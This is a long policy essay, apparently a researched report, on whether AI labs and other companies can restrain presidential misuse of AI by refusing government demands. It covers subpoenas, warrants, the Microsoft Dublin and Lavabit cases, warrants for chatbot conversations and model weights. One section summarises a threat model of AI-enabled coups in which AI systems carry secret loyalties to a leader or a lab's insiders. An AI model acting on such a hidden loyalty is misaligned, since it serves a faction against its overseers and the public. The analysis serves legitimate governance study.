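# Corporate refusal of government demands as a check on presidential misuse of AI

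## How the US government obtains data and technology from companies

The US government depends on private companies for much of the information and technology it uses. Phone carriers and internet firms hold records that investigators want, and contractors build weapons. A few frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, supply AI systems to civilian and military agencies. These labs include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An administration (the president and the departments and agencies that answer to him) can request what it wants from a company, buy it, or order the company to provide it. The company's freedom to refuse depends mostly on which of these the administration chooses.

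### Asking and buying

Companies are not legally bound to comply with a government request. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use a new model, Mythos, for cybersecurity defense. It had briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company could use the model, and it later gave government partners access. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic also put its own resources into securing critical software, at no cost to its national security customers. The company did this voluntarily. Still, a government's request carries more weight than most, because the official who makes it may soon be awarding contracts or writing rules.

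The government buys data and technology through contracts. It negotiates the terms with the company, and ordinarily either side can decline the deal. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. (The Pentagon is the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since an executive order that September.)

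The government also buys data. Data brokers gather information from phone apps and web browsers and sell it to advertisers. Joffe-Block (2026) reported for NPR, in *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant*, that police departments and federal agencies buy from the same industry, including phone location records in bulk. FBI director Kash Patel confirmed at a congressional hearing in March 2026 that the bureau buys commercially available information, according to Tech Newsday's *FBI resumes buying Americans' location data from brokers for investigations* (2026). He called the practice consistent with the Constitution.

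In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to obtain phone location records. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, explains that government lawyers justify these purchases by reading the ruling as covering only records that the government compels a company to disclose, not records it buys. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* cites Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who compares this to police who have no warrant and pay a landlord a hundred dollars for the spare key to a tenant's home. Agencies can also use brokers to get around some legal limits on sales, because a company that may not sell data to the government can sell it to a broker, who can then sell it to the government.

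### Orders, and who must approve them

A company that refuses an order can ultimately face a legal penalty. Most orders require the company to hand over something it already has, such as messages, customer records or encryption keys, which lawyers call compelled disclosure. A few require it to do work, such as writing software or changing a product, which is compelled assistance.

The most common tool is the subpoena, a written demand for documents or testimony that an official can usually send without first asking a judge. Federal agencies issue administrative subpoenas under powers granted by Congress. Prosecutors obtain subpoenas through a grand jury, a panel of citizens that investigates crimes and decides whether to bring charges. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Grand Jury* (2025) describes the grand jury as an arm of the district court that summons it.

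If a company ignores an administrative subpoena, the agency generally cannot punish it directly. In most cases the agency must ask a court to enforce the subpoena, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Subpoenas and National Security Letters in Criminal and Intelligence Investigations*. In criminal investigations, courts must enforce an administrative subpoena that meets certain conditions, according to the Service's *Administrative Subpoenas in Criminal Investigations* (2012).

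In the first half of 2025, Google received 28,622 subpoenas and Meta received 14,520, counting those from courts, grand juries and agencies together, according to *Open Letter to Tech Companies* (2026) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that has helped to fight some of these demands. The outcome depends partly on the company. On April 1, 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) sent Google a subpoena about Amandla Thomas-Johnson, an international student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest. EFF's *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (2026) shows that Google disclosed data five weeks later. By contrast, Reddit objected when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, sent it three subpoenas about 11 users who had posted criticism of ICE. Reddit said the First Amendment appeared to protect the posts, and the government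 withdrew the demands, EFF reports.

A warrant is harder to get, because a judge or magistrate who is independent of the investigation must first find probable cause, roughly a good reason to believe that the search will produce evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe what the police may search. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) arose from a warrant that required Google to produce data on every phone within 150 meters of a robbed credit union around the time of the robbery. The Court held that police conduct a search when they demand a person's phone location data from a technology company, even if the data covers only a short period, so they generally need a warrant. It left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid. Because the case concerned data that police demanded, agencies can still argue that they need no warrant for location data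 they buy.

The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* requires the government to get a warrant to make a provider hand over the contents of messages that have been in electronic storage for 180 days or less. For older messages, the statute also allows a subpoena or a lesser court order, but a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email of any age.

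A court order is any command from a judge. In disputes over customer records, the term often means, more narrowly, an order that a judge grants when investigators offer specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation, which is a lower standard than probable cause. Investigators may also ask the court for a gag order, which forbids the company from telling anyone about the demand. Some government orders don't need a judge's approval first. For example, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense.

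A company that disobeys a judge's order can be held in contempt of court. Civil contempt pressures the company to comply, for example through a fine that grows every day, while criminal contempt punishes it for having disobeyed. The sanctions include fines and, in extreme cases, jail, according to the Brennan Center. For a company, jail would mean jailing its executives. Only courts can hold a company in contempt, so an ICE official who signs a subpoena cannot do this to Google for ignoring it. A judge can if Google disobeys a court order to comply with the subpoena.

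### What a frontier lab sells

AI labs mostly sell access to models that they run themselves, on servers they own or rent. The customer sends a question over the internet and the model sends back an answer. Individuals do this through a website or an app. Businesses more often use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model. Anthropic sells access to its model, Claude, in both ways.

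A lab can supervise a model it hosts because every request passes through its servers. The commercial version of Claude has real-time safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. The lab can also close an account. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

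Agencies that handle classified material often want the model inside their own networks, so the lab supplies a copy that the government or a contractor installs and runs. The Pentagon has used such a version, Claude Gov, since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's role on Pentagon systems is limited to providing the model. The company cannot see the prompts that Pentagon staff enter, and it cannot access, alter or shut down the installed copy. Claude Gov includes a tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot stop the model from answering.

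Most of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it had no "kill switch" (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). It had a motive to say so, since the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to disable Claude mid-operation. But the government offered nothing to rebut the evidence, and by August it had backed away from the accusation. It seems safe to accept that Anthropic has no control over these copies, though another lab could negotiate a different arrangement.

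Anthropic can still withhold its next model. An installed copy does not change by itself, and the company cannot update it piece by piece like ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which replaces the old one after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested it. If a lab stopped cooperating, the government would still have a working model, but it would slowly fall behind newer ones.

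Whether the model is hosted or installed, it usually comes with a usage policy, a set of rules on what the customer may do with it, which the customer accepts by contract. A usage policy might forbid mass surveillance of Americans, for example, though the lab can enforce it on a copy like Claude Gov only through the contract. The Pentagon instead wants an "all lawful uses" term, which lets the government use the model for anything the law permits, with no further limits set by the company.

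### Four acts that people call refusal

News reports use "refusal" for acts with very different legal consequences. The mildest is declining to sell. Google did this in June 2018, when it said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, after employees protested. A company can also keep selling but refuse to change its contract terms, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it rejected the "all lawful uses" term. Neither act is normally illegal, because companies don't have to sell to the government or accept the terms it proposes unless a law such as the Defense Production Act requires them to.

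Once the government has issued an order, the company can contest it in court. Apple did so in 2016, when it asked a judge to cancel an order to write software that would help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. Such a challenge is also lawful, and a company that loses will normally obey the order.

A company that declines a government contract breaks no rule, but one that loses its last appeal and still withholds customer records that a judge has ordered it to produce is in contempt of court. The judge can keep raising the fines, and the administration has the courts on its side. Arguments about "corporate resistance" often treat these two kinds of refusal as the same.

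### What counts as misuse

Presidential misuse of AI is an administration's use of AI to repress people or employ force in ways that are illegal or that escape the checks that normally restrain a president.

The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations. Each record reveals little, and no agency has enough staff to read them all. Amodei argues that powerful AI removes this practical limit on mass surveillance because it can automatically assemble scattered data into a detailed picture of any person's life, and do so for very large numbers of people.

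The government has also used subpoenas to target political opponents. In the months before February 2026, DHS sent technology companies hundreds of administrative subpoenas for the names, email addresses and phone numbers behind accounts that tracked or criticized ICE. The New York Times reported this, citing four officials and technology employees, and *DHS Collecting Big Tech Users' Personal Data, Issuing Subpoenas For ICE-Related Criticism* (Military.com, 2026) says the companies confirmed it. In late May, the Justice Department sent the same kind of subpoena to Reddit and X and told them to pass the information directly to ICE, according to *As Detainees Strike Across the US, Tech Helps Trump Hunt ICE Watchers* (Ruddock, 2026). Officials can pick out a few hundred critics by hand, but with a capable AI model they could search the posts of millions of people, rank the authors by hostility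 and draft the subpoenas.

The last case is the use of force without human soldiers who might refuse. A president who wants to use the military unlawfully, such as against protesters, needs many people to carry out his orders, and American service members have a duty to disobey plainly illegal ones. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no person involved, so no one can refuse. Amodei raises a related concern when he writes that such weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the critical judgment of professional troops, although his main objection is that current AI is too unreliable.

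None of this requires the administration to break the law. Buying bulk data is the clearest example of a practice that may be lawful but that many people would still call misuse. Members of both parties in Congress have opposed it, and Amodei believes that where AI-driven mass surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with the technology. In its dealings with the labs, the Pentagon has maintained that the law is the only limit it should have to accept.

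## The argument that company refusal can restrain a president

If the law is the only limit on how an administration uses AI, a harmful practice that the law permits will go ahead unless someone refuses to take part, and so will an illegal one, at least until a court steps in. In the past, the people who could refuse were mostly soldiers, officials and clerks. The argument for company refusal is that AI can do part of their work and a few companies supply the AI, so some of the power to refuse moves to those companies. It is harder to establish whether they could use that power to stop a president.

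### Rulers depend on people who can refuse

In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990), the political scientist Gene Sharp argues that rulers have no power of their own. A ruler needs people who accept his right to rule, obey him, work for him, and bring skills and knowledge he lacks. He also needs money, transport and communications, which other people provide. Even his power to punish depends on help, because he can't jail anyone without police and guards. Sharp adds that the more closely a ruler wants to control people, the more help he needs. Watching a whole population used to take a very large staff, any of whom could quit, leak or do the job badly.

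Sharp argues that a ruler can deal with isolated opponents one by one, so people must withdraw their cooperation on a large scale and keep refusing after the punishments begin. He calls this "corporate resistance", meaning collective resistance rather than resistance by businesses. How far it frustrates a ruler depends on how many people disobey, how many institutions stop cooperating, and how much he relies on those institutions.

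In Gene Sharp's theory, institutions such as religious groups, occupational groups, economic groups and local governments matter because they let people act together. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a review essay, explains that these institutions offset a ruler's power best when they are numerous and spread widely through society. The frontier AI industry has only a handful of companies. Sharp's theory supports the claim that presidents need cooperation, but it suggests that one company's refusal would matter much only if the president relied heavily on that company.

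### AI can do some of their work

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. An autocracy that used AI instead would not face those limits. He thinks democracies are at risk too. They normally have safeguards against turning the military and intelligence agencies on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around those safeguards. His main fear about autonomous weapons is too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

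Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the same idea further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought. They argue that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and so would no longer need human supporters to seize power. They also warn that someone inside an AI project could build a system with a secret loyalty, or that a small group there could keep the most powerful capabilities for itself. In either case, a company's leaders could be the ones who seize power.

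The evidence that AI can replace people is much stronger for desk work than for the use of force. CEPA's *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance* describes linguists and analysts as scarce, and a model that translates and summarizes messages can do part of their work. But arrests still require officers, and Amodei himself says drone warfare is not yet fully autonomous, so for now a president could replace many clerks with AI but few soldiers.

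Amodei also has an interest in the question, since he was negotiating with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons when he published the essay. That is a reason to check his predictions, such as his suggestion that AI could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never say so openly. His basic point about staffing does not depend on those predictions.

### Some of the power to refuse moves to companies

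An agency that replaces analysts with a model starts to depend on the model's supplier. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, argue that this dependence moves policymaking from Congress and the civil service into procurement contracts, where the public has no say. They mean this as a criticism, but it supports the claim that suppliers gain power, since a company can now object to a contract clause where a civil servant could once object to a task.

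*Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, gives the best-developed account of how companies use such power. The title refers to large companies, such as Apple, Google and Facebook, that stand between the government and people's data. Rozenshtein argues that these companies have financial and ideological reasons to resist government surveillance, as well as reasons to assist it. Many scholars had expected them to make surveillance easier, because a government can control a few large firms more easily than a mass of users and small providers, and because firms have their own motives to help, such as pleasing regulators or selling data.

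*Surveillance Intermediaries* describes three ways companies can resist government surveillance. They can insist on formal legal process, do the minimum it requires, and sue when they think a demand goes too far. They can design products that make surveillance harder, as Apple did when it hardened the iPhone against access even by Apple. And they can campaign to turn legislators and the public against a surveillance practice.

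These companies mostly hold data, whereas a frontier lab mostly supplies a capability, and this changes what refusal can achieve. An investigator can't get the contents of a Gmail account from Google's competitors, but a judge can order Google to produce them. A lab is usually free to decline a sale, but the government can turn to another lab, since several make models that can do similar work.

Even among companies that hold data, resistance is the exception. *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review* that responds to Rozenshtein, notes that Facebook, Google and Twitter each handed over at least some information in response to about 80 percent of the requests they received from US law enforcement in the first half of 2017. This doesn't show that the companies were too compliant, since many of the requests were presumably proper. The chapter argues that companies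 both help and resist, depending on their incentives at the time.

Neither Rozenshtein nor Amodei treats company refusal as a sufficient safeguard. In his article, Rozenshtein warns against relying on these companies to make up for a lack of democratic control, partly because they may win public trust "that may ultimately prove unearned". In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), he argues that the rules for military AI should come from legislation rather than negotiation between the Pentagon and a company. Amodei calls for new civil liberties laws, perhaps including a constitutional amendment, and suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee the most powerful systems. He also lists AI companies among the actors that might misuse AI to gain power, and says ordinary corporate governance is probably not enough to control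 them.

### Six conditions for stopping a misuse

A company's refusal stops a misuse only if all of the following are true:

1. Knowledge: the company knows about the misuse, or has good reason to suspect it.
2. Legal freedom: no law, order or contract obliges the company to help.
3. Ability to withhold: the company can actually deny the government the capability.
4. Willingness: the people who run the company decide to refuse.
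5. Ability to bear punishment: the company can take whatever the administration does in response without giving in.
6. Absence of a substitute: the government can't get what it needs from another company or a freely available model.

Because refusal works only if all six conditions hold, its chance of success can't be higher than that of the least likely condition, and will usually be lower. If, for illustration, each condition independently had a 90 percent chance of holding, all six would hold about 53 percent of the time. At 80 percent each, the figure drops to about 26 percent.

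In practice, the conditions affect one another. A company with many private customers can better afford to lose government business, which probably makes it more willing to refuse. A company may see no point in refusing if it expects a rival to take the job.

A government has a strong reason to try to override a company's legal freedom to refuse when it has no substitute for that company, and little reason when it can easily replace it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders at a meeting in February 2026 that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. But he also warned that it might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without restrictions, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

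The Forethought report recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would make it harder for the leaders of any one lab to seize power. But this arrangement would also give a president other suppliers to turn to when one refuses.

### A worked case: a list of protest organizers

Suppose a president tells a federal agency to identify the people who organize protests against him. The agency buys phone location records from a data broker and gives them to an AI model. The model picks out phones that appeared at several protests, keeps those that arrived hours before the crowd, and finds where each one spends the night. It matches those addresses to names in other commercial data. Finally, it reads each person's public posts and ranks the people by how likely they are to be organizers.

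Whether the company knows about such misuse depends largely on where the model runs. If the agency uses an installed copy like Claude Gov, the company can't see the prompts, so nobody there can decide whether to refuse. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company might notice, but the agency could split the job into harmless-looking steps. For example, it could ask which phones visited two places on the same day, which a traffic planner might also ask.

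A whistleblower might tell the company anyway. Agencies maintain that they may lawfully buy location records, but that does not oblige an AI company to analyze them. If the company's usage policy forbids mass surveillance of Americans, it can say that the agency is breaking its contract. A company that has accepted an "all lawful uses" term has given up that objection and would have to argue that the list itself is illegal, for example because it singles people out for protected speech.

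Even a company that is free to refuse can restrain a president only if it is able to withhold the model. If the company hosts the model, it can close the agency's account the day it refuses. If the agency runs an installed copy, the company can withhold only the next version, and the agency would probably finish its list long before it needed an update.

The company's leaders must also be willing to call this a misuse. The agency would probably say it was investigating violence at protests, which might be partly true in some cases. A list of 300 names may not look like mass surveillance, even though the agency searched millions of people's records to make it. Executives with a large government contract have a reason to accept the official explanation.

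If a company refuses, the administration may punish it. After Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. The district court ruled in August 2026 that this was unlawful retaliation. A company facing the same choice could not be sure it would win a lawsuit, or that it could afford to wait for the ruling.

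The company might endure all this and still not stop the agency from getting the list. Another lab could take the job, or the agency could run a freely available model on its own computers. Much of the work does not need advanced AI, since finding phones that were present at two places is an ordinary database search. The newest models would mainly save labor in matching names and reading posts. Refusal would be more likely to prevent a misuse that only the most capable models could carry out, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems.

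### Delaying, exposing and raising the cost

A refusal that does not stop a misuse may still delay it, make it harder to carry out, or expose it to people who can act against it. None of these effects requires all six conditions to hold.

A company's refusal delays the government only if the government can't immediately replace what the company withholds. Replacement can be slow in classified work. According to the court, the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting the clearance it needed to support top secret projects. If an administration had to vet a new supplier in the same way, the protests or election it wanted the model for might be over before the replacement was ready. If a rival already had clearance, the delay could be much shorter.

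Refusal can also limit how much the government gets. In 2006, Google refused to comply with a Justice Department subpoena for the search queries of millions of users, which the government wanted as evidence to defend an online child protection law. *Cooperation or Resistance?* reports that Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL had complied with similar subpoenas without objection. Google eventually had to hand over only some of the records.

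In Sharp's terms, a company's refusal may also make the president depend on more people again. An agency that can't get the best AI models may have to use a weaker one and hire analysts to make up the difference. This costs more, and any of the analysts might object, resign or talk to a reporter.

Delay and expense also hinder legitimate government work. A company that slows the search for protest organizers might use the same methods to slow the search for a bomber. Rozenshtein counts this as a drawback, particularly when a company designs products that prevent lawful surveillance.

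A company can expose misuse only if it knows about it and is free to speak. It doesn't need to control the model, and the government can't undo the exposure by switching suppliers. A lawsuit puts the practice before a judge, and a public campaign brings it to Congress. Rozenshtein argues that companies strengthen judicial and congressional checks on surveillance agencies, along with checks inside the executive branch, such as pressure from trade or foreign relations officials. Anthropic's dispute had some of this effect. Amodei and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had exchanged emails and draft contract language about surveillance and autonomous weapons for three months, and the lawsuit put those emails in the court record.

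Exposure helps only if someone acts on it. A judge who learns about the list of protest organizers can block it if it breaks the law. If the list is legal, only Congress, the voters or the president's own officials could stop it.

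## Refusing to hand over data or keys: Microsoft and Lavabit

A company that receives an order for something it already has must obey unless a court agrees that the order is unlawful. In 2013 two email providers tried to resist such orders. Microsoft, whose order came from a drug investigation, withheld a customer's emails for more than four years and paid no fine. Lavabit, a small firm with one owner, gave up its encryption keys in less than six weeks. Its order came from the Espionage Act investigation of Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor who had leaked secret documents about government surveillance. The cases show how much legal freedom a company has once a judge has signed an order, but not how judges would treat a president's demand for the messages of people who had only criticized him.

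### The emails in Dublin

In December 2013, federal agents investigating drug trafficking asked James Francis, a magistrate judge in New York, for a warrant covering everything in one Microsoft customer's email account. He found probable cause and issued it under the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law that governs when providers must disclose their customers' communications. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in *Microsoft v. United States* (2016) that Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but withheld the emails, which it stored only in Dublin.

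Microsoft stored emails near where customers said they lived to make the service faster, not to hide them from investigators. It did not verify those locations. Its staff could retrieve the emails from offices in the United States, but the two sides disputed whether Congress had given judges the power to make Microsoft do so.

The government argued that the warrant worked like a subpoena, which can require a company to produce documents it controls wherever it keeps them. Microsoft replied that Congress had chosen the word "warrant", and that American warrants traditionally apply only inside the United States. Francis agreed with the government. He pointed out that a criminal could put his emails out of reach by lying about where he lived, and that getting evidence through treaties with other countries was cumbersome. The district court's chief judge, Loretta Preska, upheld his decision.

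Microsoft still withheld the emails. A company generally can't appeal this kind of ruling until a court has held it in contempt, so Microsoft and the government jointly asked Preska to hold Microsoft in contempt. She did so without imposing a penalty. The Department of Justice's *Motion to Vacate the Judgment of the Court of Appeals* (2018) explains that the government could seek sanctions only if the criminal investigation changed materially, or if Microsoft lost its appeal and still refused.

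In July 2016 the Second Circuit ruled for Microsoft. Courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The government conceded that the Act's warrant provisions did not apply abroad, but argued that nothing relevant would happen there, since Microsoft would hand over the emails in the United States. The court held that the Act mainly protects the privacy of users' messages, and that Microsoft would invade that privacy in Dublin, where it would collect the emails on the government's behalf. The ruling did not depend on who the customer was, so it would also have protected an American whose emails were stored in Ireland.

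### The CLOUD Act

The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal on February 27, 2018. Less than four weeks later, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act as part of a large spending bill, and the president signed it the same day. The Act requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether that data is inside or outside the United States.

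Microsoft would not concede that the new law applied to the old warrant, so the government applied for a new one on March 30, and a magistrate judge issued it that day. The U.S. Supreme Court declared the case moot in *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018) because the two sides had nothing left to dispute. It also vacated the Second Circuit's judgment, so Microsoft's victory is no longer binding law.

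U.S. Congress' *CLOUD Act* (2018) gives providers one new way to challenge an order. A provider can ask a court to cancel or narrow the order if the provider reasonably believes that the customer is neither a "United States person" (a category that includes citizens) nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign country. The judge can grant the request only after finding that disclosure would in fact break that law, that the customer is a foreigner living abroad, and that the interests of justice favor the change. To qualify, a country must have an agreement with the United States in force, and its own laws must give providers similar chances to object.

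This challenge would not help an American a president wanted to target. Suppose an agency got a warrant for the emails of a protest organizer in Ohio, and her provider stored them in Dublin. The provider could not use the new challenge even if disclosure would break Irish law. It could still argue that the agency lacked probable cause, or that the warrant punished protected speech. The Act also preserves an older doctrine that lets courts weigh conflicts with foreign law, but no company could count on winning under it.

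Microsoft's refusal delayed the investigators by more than four years, longer than a presidential term. But the delay was possible partly because the government agreed to a contempt finding without fines, and an administration in a hurry might not agree to that. Microsoft also relied on a gap in a statute, and Congress closed that gap before the Supreme Court could rule. A company has less legal freedom to refuse when Congress supports the president.

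### The key to every account

Ladar Levison owned and ran Lavabit, which sold unusually secure email. On June 28, 2013, a magistrate judge ordered the company to let the FBI collect one user's email metadata in real time. This included who wrote to whom and when, but not the contents of the messages. The court sealed the user's identity, but case documents released in 2016 left Snowden's email address visible. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard Lavabit's case, described what followed in *In Re: Under Seal* (Agee, 2014).

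That day, Levison told FBI agents he did not intend to comply. He led them to believe that he could decrypt the user's data, but said Lavabit did not want to "defeat [its] own system". The judge then issued a second order, which required unencrypted data and warned of criminal contempt. Levison ignored the FBI's requests to talk for most of the next two weeks. On July 13 he offered to collect the metadata himself for $2,000 and deliver it at the end of the order's 60 days, or occasionally before then if his schedule allowed. Daily updates would cost another $1,500. The government turned him down because it wanted the data immediately and would have had no way to check his work.

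After a hearing on July 16, Levison let the FBI install its device. But Lavabit encrypted messages as they traveled between its users and its servers, so the FBI couldn't read the data the device collected without Lavabit's private keys.

In this kind of encryption, anyone can lock a message with a public key, but unlocking it requires the matching private key. Lavabit's more than 400,000 users shared just five key pairs, one for each protocol its email used. Anyone who obtained a private key could read the traffic it protected, including passwords, and could impersonate Lavabit's server. Levison could not give the FBI one person's metadata in this way without also giving it the means to read everyone's email.

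Levison asked the district court to cancel a warrant for the keys, arguing in part that it was too broad. Judge Claude Hilton refused on August 1. He called the warrant "very narrow, specific" and thought it reasonable to expect that the government would not collect other users' data, even though the keys would make that possible. This left the other users with only a legal protection, which depended on the FBI taking no more than the order allowed.

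Hilton gave Lavabit until 5 p.m. the next day. Just before the deadline, Levison gave the FBI an 11-page printout of what he said were the keys, in mostly illegible 4-point type. The government told him to supply them in a standard electronic format, but he did not respond. On August 5 Hilton imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day. Two days later Levison handed over usable keys.

Levison then closed Lavabit. According to the ACLU of Virginia's *Challenge to Court Order for Encryption Key*, he believed Lavabit could not present itself as a secure email service once someone else had its keys. On its website he wrote that he would not "become complicit in crimes against the American people". The closure prevented the FBI from using the keys to monitor future email, but every customer lost the service. By the time Levison gave up the keys, the FBI had lost six weeks of data on the person it was investigating.

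The Fourth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in April 2014. Lavabit argued that the metadata surveillance law required it only to help attach the FBI's device, and that Congress had never meant this duty to include handing over encryption keys. The judges declined to decide the question because Lavabit had not raised it in the district court. Levison had told Hilton only that giving up the keys would compromise all of his network's secure communications, an objection the judges treated as a personal preference. Lavabit had also conceded at the August hearing that the government was entitled to the information it wanted. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* points out that little in the opinion suggests how the court would have ruled if Lavabit had raised the argument properly.

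### Why Microsoft could hold out longer

Microsoft was far larger than Lavabit, with more than a billion users and a team of experienced lawyers. Apple, Amazon, Verizon and other companies filed briefs supporting it. Microsoft also had less at stake in this one order. If it lost, it would have to disclose one customer's emails, whereas Lavabit would have to give up the security it was selling.

But money doesn't fully explain the difference. The Fourth Circuit noted that Lavabit and Levison never claimed they couldn't afford to litigate. Levison appeared at the July 16 hearing without a lawyer, which the court said a company like his probably should not have been allowed to do. He also ignored orders before challenging them. Microsoft produced everything it did not dispute, asked a judge to cancel the rest of the demand, and arranged to be able to appeal. This let it refuse for years without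 punishment, and a frontier lab could afford to do the same.

A lab would find it much harder to take Levison's last step and shut down. The owner of a small email service can decide overnight to close it, but to resist a single order, a lab's leaders would have to destroy a business that investors, employees and millions of customers depend on.

### Demands for conversations with AI

Homeland Security Investigations, part of DHS, has already obtained a ChatGPT user's data from OpenAI. Brewster (2025) reported the case for Forbes in October 2025, in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*, after a court in Maine unsealed the warrant. Investigators had been trying to identify the person who ran a group of child abuse sites. In online chats with an undercover agent, he described some of his ChatGPT prompts and the answers he received.

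The warrant required OpenAI to find the account that matched those exchanges and disclose the user's name, address, payment details and other conversations. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, writes that OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet. She considers this warrant properly limited because the exchanges were distinctive enough to point to one person. The FBI has since used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

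Such demands are still rare. OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data of all kinds in the second half of 2024. A year later it received 75 requests for the contents of conversations alone, according to its *Government Requests for User Data*, which excludes national security demands. By comparison, Google receives tens of thousands of subpoenas in six months. Pfefferkorn expects AI companies to receive many more demands as investigators learn what the companies can provide.

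The government probably needs a warrant for these conversations, but the courts have not settled the question. The Stored Communications Act protects the "contents" of electronic communications. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that this protection should cover prompts and a model's replies, even though a chatbot is not a person. She points out that courts have for more than 20 years treated exchanges between a person's browser and a website's server as electronic communications, and that they have also treated search queries as contents.

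It is also unclear which part of the Act applies. The Act has one set of rules for services that carry messages and another for services that store or process customers' data. For the second kind, it allows a subpoena if the government notifies the customer, although the 2010 appeals court ruling on email suggests that the Constitution requires a warrant anyway. The agent who sought the OpenAI warrant cited both sets of rules. OpenAI promises to disclose conversations to law enforcement only for a valid warrant or its equivalent, but Pfefferkorn notes that xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas.

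The greater danger for political dissent is a warrant to identify whoever typed a particular prompt. An agency could ask a lab to name everyone who had sought advice on organizing a march outside a certain federal building, even though most of them would not be suspected of anything. OpenAI's policy requires demands to unambiguously identify the accounts they concern, which gives the company a reason to object, but the policy does not bind judges. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would fight a warrant aimed at protesters, and the company's actions so far do not answer the question.

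Google faced a similar problem when location warrants like the one in *Chatrie* grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. It eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. A lab could likewise delete conversations quickly or store them in a form it cannot read. This would work even against a valid warrant, as long as the lab made the change before the demand arrived. But the lab's staff would also have less evidence to investigate how someone had misused a model.

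### Demands for model weights

A lab also has its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, so a president who obtained the weights would no longer need the lab to host it. The Pentagon already uses an installed version of Claude, so an order for weights would matter most for a newer model or one whose maker had refused to supply a copy.

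No court appears to have decided whether the government can compel a lab to hand over its weights. The Stored Communications Act fits poorly because it concerns customers' messages and records, and weights are neither. The government might cite Lavabit, where a judge issued a warrant under the same Act for encryption keys. But the Fourth Circuit did not decide whether that warrant was lawful, so the case is weak support.

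A grand jury subpoena looks more promising for the government. In the Microsoft case, the Second Circuit distinguished a customer's emails from a company's own business records, and cited a 1983 decision that a Swiss trading company had to produce records it kept abroad. A model's weights belong to the lab, so they are more like the trading company's records than a customer's emails. Keeping them abroad would probably not protect them from a subpoena.

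Still, a subpoena is a way to collect evidence. Prosecutors might have reason to examine a model's weights if they suspected a lab had stolen them from a competitor. The government would find it much harder to justify a subpoena whose real purpose was to let an agency use the model for surveillance, and a lab could ask a judge to cancel it on that ground. An administration that wanted to use the model would more likely need another power, such as the Defense Production Act.

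If a lab lost that fight, it could not undo the damage by closing its business as Levison closed his. Lavabit's keys were useful for watching future email only while people kept using Lavabit, whereas a copy of a model would keep working after the lab that made it had shut down.

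## Refusing to build something new: Apple in 2016 and the Defense Production Act

The orders against Microsoft and Lavabit covered things the companies already had. A frontier lab might instead face an order to build a new model for an administration. Two laws could support such an order. The All Writs Act lets a judge require help in carrying out a court's decisions, and the Defense Production Act lets the president direct industry in the name of national defense. Apple fought the best-known case under the All Writs Act in 2016, but the FBI dropped it before any appeals court ruled.

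### The phone in San Bernardino

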